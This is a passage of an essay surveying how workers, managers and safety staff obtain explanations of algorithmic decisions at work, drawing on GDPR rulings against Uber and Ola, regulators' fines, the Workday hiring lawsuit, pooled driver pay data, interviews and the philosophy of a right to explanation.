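An expert for the Vienna court thought CK needed much more: her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that earn the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went less far in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually"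 applied, the agency has to explain any difference between the real profile and the score CK received.

If the warehouse software had issued the warning without human involvement, and the warning had been serious enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, telling the worker about the 25-minute target might have been a sufficient explanation. She would also have had to request a copy of her data to find the scanner fault, because the court treats checking the data as part of that separate right.

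The court held that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to the relevant authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that Austria's rule that trade secrets normally block an access request was incompatible with the GDPR. This process is useful even if the person sees little, because someone independent can check whether the explanation is true.

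CK had by then waited more than five years. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law. The agency supplied nothing new, but the City of Vienna still refused to enforce the court's decision. The 2025 judgment left the Vienna court to decide what she should receive. Her case had shown that the explanation contradicted the decision, but not why.

### Drivers accused of fraud

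Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts and told the drivers it had found fraud, according to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023* (2023). The drivers asked for their data and the reasoning behind the decisions. Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud, after which a specialised team investigated and two of its members had to agree. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court accepted this as meaningful human involvement in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It considered the human review "nothing more than a symbolic act", according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which backed the drivers. The decisions therefore counted as automated, and Uber had to explain them.

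The appeal court went further in a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Three drivers whom Ola had dismissed wanted to see their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", and to know how the company allocated rides. *Data Laws at Work* (Dubal, 2025) recounts that Ola argued the test was whether software made a decision based on the score. The court instead considered whether software alone had produced the score, because the score itself significantly affected the drivers. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of credit scores in its *SCHUFA* judgment later that year. These rulings narrow the gap left by the word "solely" for workers in the EU, because an employer cannot avoid explaining an influential score just by having a manager sign off afterwards.

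The court ordered Uber to disclose, at an aggregate level, the factors behind the deactivations and their weights. Ola had to disclose its most important criteria and their role in the decisions. In a third case, summarised by WageIndicator, drivers asked about Uber's "batched matching" system, which pairs drivers with passengers, and its "upfront pricing" system, which sets the pay for each trip. Uber objected that drivers could use the information to get round the systems and that competitors could exploit it. According to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, the court rejected similar objections in the fraud cases, finding secrecy disproportionate to the harm of unexplained dismissals. Metikoš (2023) concluded in a Dutch case note, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, that the rulings had major consequences for the disputed right to an explanation.

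The drivers got much less information than the courts ordered. In the case of two drivers from the UK and Portugal, Uber responded to the order by describing its human review again, and gave no information about the profiling, the factors or the logic. In October 2023, the district court held that Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. The union that reported these figures is not neutral, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) gives the same ones. Dubal reported in January 2025 that Uber had still not given adequate information in the pay case either.

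An advocate for the drivers told Dubal that the data Ola handed over were worthless. Dubal quotes Ola's list of what determines ride allocation, but the list comes from a privacy notice dated 2018, well before the lawsuit, so it is weak evidence of what the ruling produced. The list includes past cancellations, the car's fuel type and the fraud score. It opens with "such as" and gives no weights, so a driver could not work out from it how to get better rides.

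The drivers thus proved that the procedure was faulty, since no human had really decided, but whether they had committed fraud was not examined. Dubal reports that access requests by Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports platform workers, led to some drivers being reinstated, though she gives no number. In a separate case in 2021, the Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers in a default judgment, issued because Uber had not appeared (ITV News, *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud*, 2021). One driver told ITV that he also lost his work with two other ride-hailing companies, Kapten and Bolt, which suggests that a fraud label can harm workers well before a court examines the reasons for it.

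### What regulators found

Regulators can demand records across a whole workforce. *Automated decisions*, a notice from the French data protection authority CNIL, reports that its Dutch counterpart fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated deactivations. CNIL cooperated in the investigation, which began with a French complaint and covers 2018 to 2022. *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825M over automated suspensions and deactivations*, a press report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site, says that Uber temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud and that a computer sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. Uber says that the suspensions were usually brief and denies ever having automated permanent deactivation. If the authority is right, it established a pattern that no driver could have seen from the reasons for his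 own deactivation, though the fine goes to the state and does not reopen any driver's account.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery platform Glovo. In June 2021, after an inspection, it fined the company €2.6 million. The Garante found that Foodinho had not adequately told riders how its rating system worked, had not ensured that the results were accurate, and had no procedure for riders to reach a human or contest a decision. It ordered the company to verify its data and to prevent customers' and restaurants' ratings from having discriminatory effects.

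The second fine, €5 million in November 2024, followed an inquiry that the Garante opened after a rider died in a road accident in Florence in 2022. After his death, Foodinho sent him a standard message saying it had deactivated his account for breaching its terms. The message gave a reason, but anyone who knew the facts could see that the reason was absurd, and apparently nobody who knew them had read the message before it was sent. The Garante ordered Foodinho to rewrite such messages, among other measures.

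### Mobley v. Workday: disclosure through a lawsuit

American job applicants usually have no equivalent of the GDPR's access right, so they have to sue first and get documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand evidence from the other. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

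In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed claims of discriminatory impact to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed other applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim. In July 2025, she ordered Workday to identify the customers that had enabled certain AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. She did not decide in these orders whether the software discriminates.

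To settle that question, Mobley needs rejection rates by age for a large number of people, which even truthful explanations of all his own rejections would not give him. A lawsuit is one of the few ways to get those rates, but he had to file his claims before he could see the evidence for them.

### What drivers' pooled records showed about pay

Uber drivers in the UK got data on many people without suing. Uber used to set fares there by time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023, it introduced dynamic pricing, under which the fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. Fares no longer appeared in drivers' weekly reports, and Uber barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

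In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used drivers' own records to reconstruct how fares were split between Uber and its drivers. Worker Info Exchange made access requests on behalf of 258 drivers and obtained records of over 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver but nothing that linked payments to trips, so the researchers had to match them by timestamp.

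Uber had said that its share remained stable. The mean was still 25% after the change, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept over half the fare. It also took a larger percentage of expensive fares, which an average of percentages doesn't reflect. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 in 2020–2022 to £11.70 in 2023–2024. They do not report adjusting these figures for inflation, so some of the 38% rise may reflect higher prices.

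Hourly pay fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation and counting the time drivers spent waiting for work. By Uber's definition, which leaves out waiting time, it fell only from £37.01 to £35.91. Both measures are before fuel, insurance and maintenance. Of 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. This group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper calls that a larger drop than in the whole sample, but it is about 8%, compared with 14% for the inflation-adjusted figures, so the two sets of figures were probably calculated differently.

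The claim that pay became less predictable is weaker. The researchers trained models on one year's trips and tested them on another's, scoring them by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, which they take as a sign that drivers' experience had lost its value. But a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024. These older models should also have failed if dynamic pricing had made old knowledge useless, so the −54 may reflect an unstable model more than a change in drivers' pay.

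The sample is also small compared with the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and drivers who sign up with a campaigning organisation may have had more trouble than most. Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because demand and the number of drivers also changed. The figures on Uber's share are firmer, because the split of each fare is part of the pricing.

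One driver told the researchers that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. Uber could have explained that trip accurately, listing the time, place and demand, and truthfully added that its average share was 25%. The driver still would not have known that Uber tends to keep a larger share of expensive fares, because that pattern only appears when many drivers combine their records.

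*FairFare* (2025), by Calacci and colleagues, similarly gathered data on 76,625 rides from 45 American drivers to support a campaign for a bill. Passengers paid $24.71 per ride on average, of which drivers received $13.60 in base pay, plus $2.82 in tips. Base pay was 55% of the charge, but the rest doesn't all go to Uber, since it can include fees.

### Does disclosure help workers who have no power?

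Dubal thinks laws like the GDPR mistakenly treat workers like consumers, who can switch to another company if they dislike what one does with their data. An employer has legal authority to direct the work, so a worker who learns the rule still has to follow it, and she may fear retaliation for asking. Few low-paid workers could analyse the files anyway.

Her second objection is that many systems have no fixed rule to explain, because they compare workers with one another and keep changing. According to leaked documents she cites, Amazon dismissed warehouse workers whose productivity fell into the bottom quarter. Suppose the warehouse in the earlier example warned the worst-scoring quarter of its workers every week, instead of everyone who reached 60. It could tell each worker exactly how to improve, but if they all cut their idle time by ten minutes, they would be working harder and the same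 number would still get warnings. Dubal would therefore prohibit automated systems from setting wages or dismissing people, much as the law bans pay below the minimum wage rather than requiring employers to disclose it.

James Farrar, a former Uber driver who founded Worker Info Exchange, sees disclosure as a way of "building worker power". In his own claim for employment rights, Uber told the tribunal that he was his own boss because he had refused 60% of the rides it offered him in a 91-hour week. He then found an onboarding document showing that he had completed more trips per hour than Uber expected of a productive driver. He concluded that drivers needed their own data to answer the company's. Farrar admits that access alone achieves little, because the rules change once drivers understand them. Dubal accepts that the disclosures may help drivers to organise and to prove how closely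 the platforms control them. The two differ mainly on whether legislators should put their effort into transparency or into bans.

Disclosure has had mixed results. According to Binns and colleagues, the *FairFare* project influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride. Dubal could reply that this law is one more transparency rule. Proving that a platform controls its drivers also does not settle whether they are employees. In January 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* (2026).

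The Dutch cases are a poor test of whether explanations help workers, because Uber withheld most of the explanation. They do show that the right to an explanation is hard to enforce against a company willing to pay penalties. The pay study is a better test, and it partly supports Dubal. The drivers obtained the data and identified a harm, but Uber did not have to change anything because UK law does not cap the share it may keep. However, the bans Dubal proposes would also require disclosure. A ban on automated dismissal cannot be enforced unless someone can show that software made the decision, which Uber's drivers spent years in court to prove.

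### Workers who never asked

These cases are few, and most began with somebody who objected and had help from a union, a non-profit, a regulator or a lawyer. A small number of requests doesn't mean other workers are content. In December 2023, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023), found that Uber had made its access-request form too hard to reach in the drivers' app. Reaching the form took too many steps, and the wording of those steps did not lead drivers to it.

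The selection of cases can also make employers look better or worse than they are. The worst cases may be missing, because a worker who never learns that software scored her cannot complain. The cases probably also undercount successful explanations, though nobody knows by how much. If an employer explains a warning clearly, finds the scanner fault behind it and withdraws the warning within a week, the dispute will not appear in a law report.

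Most of the workers in these cases drove or delivered for platforms, where an app does much of the work a supervisor would do elsewhere. None of the cases involved a safety officer trying to understand a hazard alarm. They also provide little evidence about managers who receive an explanation before deciding, because the courts asked whether a human had really taken part, not whether better information would have changed that person's decision.

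## Interviews and surveys: what workers, managers and safety staff ask to be told

Interviews and surveys include workers who never complained, as well as managers and safety staff, whom the court cases mostly leave out. They show which questions come up at work and who has trouble getting an answer. But respondents can only say what they think would help, so this evidence cannot establish whether an answer would have prevented a wrong decision.

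### What workers want to know

The largest survey on the subject, Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), is also the least specific. It found that 75% of Europeans supported rules to ensure transparency in human-resources management. Support was similar for every other rule on the list: 82% for protecting workers' privacy, 77% for involving workers in the design and adoption of technology, 74% for banning fully automated decisions and 72% for limiting automated monitoring. The sample was 26,000 people, according to *EU poll shows huge support for AI at work directive*, a statement from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). A sample that large makes the percentages precise, but it is easy to agree that a rule is important, and these answers do not show what people would choose if more transparency meant less privacy. Most respondents may also never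 have worked under automated decisions or monitoring.

Some workers under algorithmic management don't know it. *Algorithmic management*, from UNI Europa, a federation of service-sector unions, puts the share of workers who don't know at one in three.

In interviews for *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), researchers asked gig workers in India who decides on orders, pay and incentives. Workers named a supervisor, a team leader, a store manager or a "central team", and many thought the app only carries out what people have decided. They may well be right, since someone at the company has to approve the pay rates. Some had protested because their pay had fallen while new hires earned more for the same work. A feature attribution of one rider's weekly pay would not have answered that complaint, because the workers needed to know who had set the two rates and why.

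Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call-centre workers in the UK and Greece for *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*. The workers had concerns about new technologies but tended to "see through" them, presumably to the management decisions behind them. If this is common, explanations that cover only the software miss part of what workers want to know.

Workers also notice patterns in a system's decisions. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers for about 90 minutes each. One of them, a crew member at a multinational chain where software assigns the stations, wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar. He suspected that the system favoured faster workers, but had no way to check. An explanation of his own assignment on one day would not have helped him much, because he wanted to know how the system shares out the good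 and bad stations over weeks.

The other recurring question is whom to ask. The same crew member missed the conversations he had with managers and colleagues before the software took over part of the coordination. Cheon and Erickson, in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), found that warehouse workers turn to online communities to make sense of the algorithms that manage them. Other workers can explain how a metric usually works, but they cannot look up what a scanner recorded on somebody else's shift. An Australian food-delivery worker and union delegate, quoted in Information Age's *AI bosses causing headaches for gig workers*, said he often has to get past a "hostile AI gatekeeper" to reach a human support officer.

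### One organisation's list of demands

The charity Privacy International has campaigned on workplace surveillance for years, and Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* is the most detailed statement of what workers should receive. It is an advocacy document and not a survey, so it shows what campaigners think workers need. It makes three demands:

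- Employers should keep a public register of every algorithm they use to manage workers. The register would give each algorithm's purpose, the importance and source of its inputs, the staff available for human review, and a log of updates.
- Every decision should come with a specific reason, the inputs that were decisive or that would have changed the outcome, and the contact details of a person who can arrange a review.
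- Workers, their representatives and public-interest groups should be able to test the algorithms repeatedly, for example on a copy that runs on simulated data.

Privacy International objects to "your deliveries are slower than expected" as a reason and wants the date, the expected number of deliveries and the actual number instead. This is better because a courier can compare the numbers with her own records.

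The demands also include two comparisons that no law discussed so far clearly requires. One is with the worker's own past results. If a platform locks out a driver because his selfie does not match his stored photo, it should give him the match percentage, the percentage required and his usual percentage. If he scored 71%, needed 80% and normally scores 93%, bad lighting would be at least as plausible an explanation as an impostor, and a reviewer could see that in seconds.

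The other comparison is with other workers' technical problems. If a platform suspends someone for allegedly faking his location, Privacy International wants the platform to disclose whether others nearby also had trouble with the app's location data. In the warehouse, this might mean telling the worker that nine of the fourteen people who used the same model of scanner that week had an unusual rise in idle time. Unlike the two explanations she received, this would have pointed to the scanner, and she could have understood it without knowing the formula.

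The difficulty is the amount of information. For a courier whose account the platform has closed, the example notice would include the number, dates and general reason for customers' reports, any risk score, and the percentage of workers in the same risk category. It would also list the teams that reviewed the case, the job titles and seniority of the people involved, and how long each team took, explain how cases move between teams, and provide a way to contest the decision. A courier preparing an appeal might want all of this, but few would read it between two deliveries.

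### The experiment on gig workers: acceptance and overload

Yang, Lu and Cooke (2025), in *Demystifying AI for the workforce*, tested how workers react to different explanations. Their participants were 1,107 gig workers from a major food-delivery platform in China. The experiment was scenario-based, so participants responded to a described decision and not to one that had cost them money. The explanations were either factual (what produced the outcome) or counterfactual, and either local or global. In the warehouse, the four combinations would look roughly like this:

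| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Idle time and late arrivals raise the score. | You had 32 idle minutes and 3 late arrivals. |
| Counterfactual | Workers who reduce their idle time get fewer warnings. | With 25 idle minutes, you would not have received a warning. |

Counterfactual explanations led to more acceptance of the AI's decision than factual ones, and local explanations led to more acceptance than global ones, but combining local and counterfactual information reduced these benefits. Yang and colleagues attribute this to cognitive load, the mental effort of processing both at once. They report that a follow-up study with a simpler scenario confirmed the results.

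It is less clear whether combining the two features is worse than using one alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acceptance on a seven-point scale is 4.0 for a factual global explanation and 4.5 for one that is either local or counterfactual, but not both. If the two benefits added up, an explanation with both features would score 5.0. A score of 4.7 would mean that the combination had reduced the benefits but was still the best of the four. A score of 4.2 would make it worse than either feature alone. The paper's abstract is compatible with both readings. *TMI AI* (2026), a press article from Macquarie University, where two of the researchers are based, says that acceptance "drops", which suggests the second. A platform deciding whether to add a counterfactual to its local explanations would need to know which reading is right.

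The amount and style of the text may matter as much as the type of explanation. *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, in Journal of Management Studies, illustrates overload with a message to a rider called Alex about his "latency in the downtown zone" and a deviation from "the optimal algorithm". The paper's better version advises him to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds if he wants to improve his rating. But the bad message contains no counterfactual, and the good one is arguably both local and counterfactual, since it is addressed to Alex and suggests what he could change. The two messages differ mainly in jargon and length. The warehouse's local counterfactual is also a single short sentence, which seems very unlikely to overwhelm anyone.

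A sensible compromise between this study and Privacy International's position is to send a short message first and make the details available to anyone who wants to challenge the decision. The experiment supports short messages for riders in traffic, but it is no reason to withhold the records from a rider who is later writing an appeal.

Acceptance is also a doubtful goal. The reported outcomes are acceptance and relations with management, and according to Macquarie University, workers who accept decisions, even negative ones, are more likely to regard the platform as fair. That benefits the platform, but a worker may accept a wrong decision because it was explained well. The warehouse worker, told that she would have avoided the warning if her idle time had been 25 minutes, might resolve to work faster and never ask about the scanner. Similarly, Alex's better message gives him something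 to do about his rating but no way to check whether it is correct.

An explanation protects workers if it makes them accept correct decisions and question wrong ones. Suppose workers accept 50% of both correct and wrong decisions without explanations, and 70% of both with them. They would then challenge only 30% of the wrong decisions, down from 50%. To detect this, researchers would have to plant errors in some of the scenarios and report acceptance separately for correct and wrong decisions.

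### Staff who have to explain decisions they did not make

Managers and front-line staff also have to deal with other people asking them for reasons. Lee and colleagues interviewed six doctors, five people in banking and five in a mixed group they call "management", which included a recruiting director, a supply-chain analyst and two crew members. Participants demonstrated their systems at their workplaces, so the researchers didn't have to rely on descriptions alone.

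At the banks, software approves or refuses loans and staff tell customers the result. One banker pointed out that customers ask her, not the system, why it turned them down. A loan officer said the system returns results like "no" or "refer with caution". He recalled two friends in very similar situations, one of whom got a loan while the other didn't, and he could only say that he didn't know why. The bankers wanted to know which factors had led to a refusal and which changes might lead to a different result, because they needed reasons they could pass on to customers. In a design exercise in the same sessions, the finance workers designed explanations for their customers rather than for themselves.

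They also wanted to correct the system. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical or insurance problems or natural disasters. They thought the system had missed these circumstances, and it gave them little chance to add them. In such cases, a better explanation of the refusal would only help bankers defend a decision they believe is wrong.

These customers were borrowers, but a supervisor who hands a worker a warning is in much the same position. Lee and colleagues call it *accountability-authority asymmetry* when the system has taken over the decision but a person still has to answer for it. They cite a related finding from *Caught in the Loop* (2026), by Özdemir and others, that front-line supervisors are held accountable for outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest.

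The evidence on recruiters here is thin. It comes from HR professionals whom the Joint Research Centre interviewed for its work on hiring and from one other person, the recruiting director. His team starts from the AI's recommendation and usually follows it. Anyone who disagrees with it has to explain why to the team, while anyone who accepts it does not, so choosing somebody else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

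This is a problem for laws that rely on a reviewer's authority to override. The recruiting director could legally choose another candidate every time, but he would have to argue with his colleagues each time he did. An explanation might help if it gave him grounds for disagreeing, such as a qualification the system had ignored. A list of reasons in favour of the recommended candidate would make disagreement harder. Employers could also ask reviewers to justify approvals, as Colorado's draft record-keeping rules would require.

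The doctors' situation was different because they evaluate and reject the system's suggestions as a normal part of their work. One radiologist wanted the software to show when its performance might be limited, for instance because the scan slices differed in thickness or angle from those it was trained on. Several participants wanted to see the alternatives the system had evaluated. Experts preferred short signals they could compare with their own judgment, while trainees needed fuller reasoning to learn from. The radiologist complained that everyone gets the same display.

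Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a system's role from the effect of the industry. Everyone who had to explain automated refusals worked in finance, so their needs may come from banking rather than from their position between system and customer. The interviews are also older than the paper. Results from the design exercise appeared in 2024, so participants were describing systems that predate the AI agents of 2026.

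Warehouse managers seem to have more room to act than the recruiting director. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* describes them as "context probers" who investigate the circumstances behind the tracking data. This contradicts the view of some media theorists that such managers can no longer make decisions because the algorithm's decisions are considered more reliable. Such a manager might have found the scanner fault by walking over and asking what happened between two scans. To do that, he needs to know when the idle minutes occurred more than he needs an explanation of the score.

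In the OECD's survey, 60% of managers said that algorithmic tools had improved the quality of their decisions, crediting more information, faster decisions and more autonomy. This is their opinion of their own work, and the survey did not check how many of their decisions turned out to be right. Nearly two-thirds of managers who use such tools also had at least one concern about them. Managers in the United States commonly believe the tools reduce bias, while those in Europe and Japan are more likely to see no effect or an increase.

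### What safety staff need

Researchers seem to have rarely asked safety officers and accident investigators what they need to know about an AI system. Most publications are by experts writing about risks in general. *Artificial intelligence for worker management*, from the EU's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA, uses a European survey of enterprises and in-depth interviews with experts. Its summary lists lack of transparency, mistrust and a loss of power for workers among the risks to safety and health, alongside work intensity and performance pressure. On this view, leaving people without an explanation can itself harm them, because they work under a system they cannot predict or influence. EU-OSHA also identifies possible benefits, such as better monitoring of hazards.

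SafetyNews, a New Zealand trade publication, lists recommendations, including that developers be required to tell employers how a tool works and makes decisions. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *AI Act & AI Systems for Occupational Health and Safety* examines the legal question of how the AI Act affects safety tools such as wearables and cobots (robots that work alongside people). Koch, Shayboun and Kifokeris deal more with practice, in a study of health and safety at a multinational building contractor in Sweden. They discuss the concern that people may be unable to interpret a system's recommendations and so may follow faulty advice. This concern is about imagined future workplaces, so it doesn't show how often people follow faulty advice for this reason.

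Factory research is more concrete, though it is mostly about production. For *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022), researchers interviewed four people connected with a factory, including a process engineer who supervises operators and a member of the data lab. They reported these needs:

- New operators welcome any help, including explanations, but graphs and dashboards are no use to operators.
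- Team leaders can use graphs as well as text.
- Process engineers want to examine every decision that went wrong, and to understand the general model.
- Experienced staff need no explanation for decisions that are obvious to them.

Four interviews are too few to generalise from, and some of the claims about operators come from the engineer who supervises them. There is also some reason to doubt the last claim, because an experienced operator who considers a decision obvious will skip the explanation even when the decision is wrong.

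*Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (2023) describes a similar range of users in the EXPLAIN project. In its pulp-mill example, operators can accept or reject recommended actions, and their experience heavily influences their choice. The paper suggests using counterfactuals to help them understand a recommendation.

The most useful example for safety is a system by Mohapatra and colleagues that estimates workers' fatigue from wearable sensors, described in the literature survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026). SHAP identified chest movement and maximum heart rate as the strongest predictors, and a dashboard shows the worker's physical signs and a fatigue score in near real time. According to the survey, the dashboard gives an operator or scheduler no instruction to act on. It describes this problem as typical of SHAP and LIME, whose results data scientists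 can interpret but people on the factory floor can rarely use.

An instruction alone would create a problem. If the monitor displays only "Relieve the press operator within ten minutes", the shift leader can act at once but has no reason to suspect that heat in the hall has raised everyone's heart rate or that the operator's chest strap is loose. If the message adds "because of high heart rate", the shift leader can check the temperature and the strap after sending the relief. Shift leaders therefore need the instruction first, then a short reason that they can compare with what they see.

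They also need to know how often an alarm is real. If a worker becomes dangerously tired in 20 of 1,000 night shifts, a monitor that detects 90% of these cases will catch 18. If it also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 980 shifts, that adds 49 alarms, so only 18 of the 67 (27%) are real. A shift leader who has read only the accurate claim that the monitor "detects 90% of fatigue" will trust each alarm too much at first, and may trust alarms too little after several false ones.

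The two workers whom the monitor missed are a harder case, because a local explanation accompanies an output and in those shifts there was no alarm to explain. A safety officer can find such gaps only by knowing the system's operating limits, for example that it doesn't work when a strap slips or on people who take heart medication. The clearest request for this information in any of the interviews comes from the radiologist, who wanted the software to flag when a scan was unlike its training data.

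Timing is a related problem in control rooms. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) points out that operators of automated process plants become disengaged, then are suddenly needed when the automation fails and an alarm sounds. They have to diagnose the problem and respond in the time available. They may not be able to read an explanation that covers every contributing signal at that moment, even if it is correct, so they need to learn the system's limits in training.

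An accident investigator has more time but depends on what the plant recorded. *Managing the unexpected* recommends studying the data in "historians", the databases where plants store operating records, for signs of operator error, and notes that little research has done so. An investigator would probably also need the AI system's timestamped inputs and outputs, the version and alarm threshold in use, and a record of who saw each alarm and what they did. An explanation written after the accident cannot replace these records, because if the plant didn't save the sensor readings, nobody can establish whether the monitor missed a tired worker or the shift leader ignored an alarm.

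### What people cannot report about their own needs

Interviewees ask about problems they have noticed. The warehouse worker would probably ask why her score was so high or how to lower it. She would have no reason to ask about scanner faults until somebody suspected one, even though that information would have cleared her. An applicant who doesn't suspect discrimination won't ask how the system treats career gaps. A list of what interviewees say they need therefore probably understates the need for data checks and comparisons between groups.

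People may also ask for explanations that they would not use. A manager can want the reasons behind a roster and still approve next week's without reading them. Someone who says an explanation helped her may mean that she felt more confident, which can happen even if her decision did not improve.

### Who needs what, and when

The rows on workers and front-line staff draw mainly on interviews and campaigners' demands. Few researchers have asked safety officers and investigators what they want to be told, so those rows are based mostly on what their jobs require.

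| Group | Question | Useful form | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers and applicants | Were my data right, what would have changed the result, and who can correct it? | Recorded values and their source, one achievable change, a contact; more detail on request | With the decision, in time to challenge it |
| Worker representatives | Who gets the worse shifts, scores or pay over time? | Allocation criteria, group comparisons, a version to test | Before introduction and after each update |
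| Front-line staff who pass on decisions | What can I tell this person, and what can they do next? | Plain reasons, a counterfactual, a way to add missing circumstances | Before the conversation |
| Managers and recruiters | Is there a reason to reject this recommendation? | Reasons for and against, alternatives, missing information | Before they decide |
| Machine and control-room operators | What should I do now, and is the alarm plausible? | A short instruction with one checkable reason | During the alarm; limits in training |
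| Safety officers | Which hazards does the system miss or create? | Operating limits, rates of missed and false alarms, effects on pace and breaks | Before use, then regularly |
| Accident investigators | What happened, in what order, and who knew? | Time-stamped logs of data, outputs, versions and human actions | After the event, from records made at the time |

Some of these needs conflict, most obviously over privacy. A safety officer investigating missed alarms may want heart rates, which workers may not want their employer to keep. Even statistics can reveal too much. If a notice says that 20% of a five-person team is in the high-risk category, everyone will start guessing who that one person is. The factory interviews also showed that explanations tailored to each operator might help the operators but would make work harder for the team leaders and engineers they call for help.

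Employers and vendors are in conflict with workers and their representatives over trade secrets. Privacy International suggests that companies consider sharing source code and training data, but accepts that they could provide information in confidence under collective agreements. A union expert could then check whether a formula is fair without publishing it. But if the expert finds that lateness counts too heavily, the union may be unable to tell its members exactly why it is objecting.

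Employers also worry that workers will use explanations to game the system. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, interviewed 37 managers at digital labour platforms about the tactics that food and grocery couriers use against algorithms. They conclude that platforms continually adapt to these tactics, which may leave workers with less room to act. These interviews give only the managers' view, but Lee and colleagues cite the warehouse study to make a similar point about workers playing "work games", in which they appear to comply while subverting the metrics.

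The risk of gaming depends on what the employer discloses. A worker who knows that the warehouse system counts a minute without a scan as idle could spread out her scans to avoid gaps. The list of her own 32 recorded idle minutes, with times, would help her much less with gaming, and she needs it to find the scanner fault. An employer who fears gaming therefore has a reason to be careful with exact weights and thresholds, but hardly any reason to withhold a worker's own records. If the weights themselves are at fault, someone outside management still has to see them, and a representative bound by confidentiality may be the best available choice.

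## The theoretical dispute: when should an explanation help a reviewer catch an error?

The warehouse supervisor may still sign the wrong warning even if he gets the score of 70, the reasons for it and time to read them, which is what managers ask for in interviews. Philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists disagree about whether the reasons should make that mistake less likely. Much of the disagreement is about what he can do with them.

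### Why reasons might expose errors

Bad decisions often rest on bad reasons, and people need to know those reasons to object to them. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that stating a system's reasons lets other people judge whether it used the right factors and combined them sensibly. For example, a recruiter who learns that a system marked an applicant down for a career gap can object even if every fact on the CV is correct.

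Reasons can also show reviewers where their own knowledge applies. If the display lists the worker's idle minutes by time of day, the supervisor may remember that the conveyor stopped at ten past two. He already knew about the stoppage, but not that it mattered to her score. An explanation that gives only "idle time +18" is probably too general to remind him.

Buijsman adds that good explanations make checking easier, so reviewers are less likely to stop paying attention. He is replying to philosophers who think an accurate system needs no explanation. One of them, London, argues that choosing explainable systems over more accurate ones can harm patients by leaving their diseases undiagnosed. Another, Krishnan, argues that people can detect discrimination without any explanation, from the distribution of outcomes, which is the evidence Mobley needs in the Workday lawsuit. Buijsman answers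 the general argument by saying that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people ignore good advice and follow bad advice. But he concedes that current methods mostly fail to give people the understanding his argument requires.

### The worker's own defence

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on *informed self-advocacy*, a person's ability to represent her interests to decision-makers, adapt her conduct to their rules, and hold them to account for mistakes. This ability matters most in hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid. One of her examples is the school system of Washington, D.C., which used a complex scoring model in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

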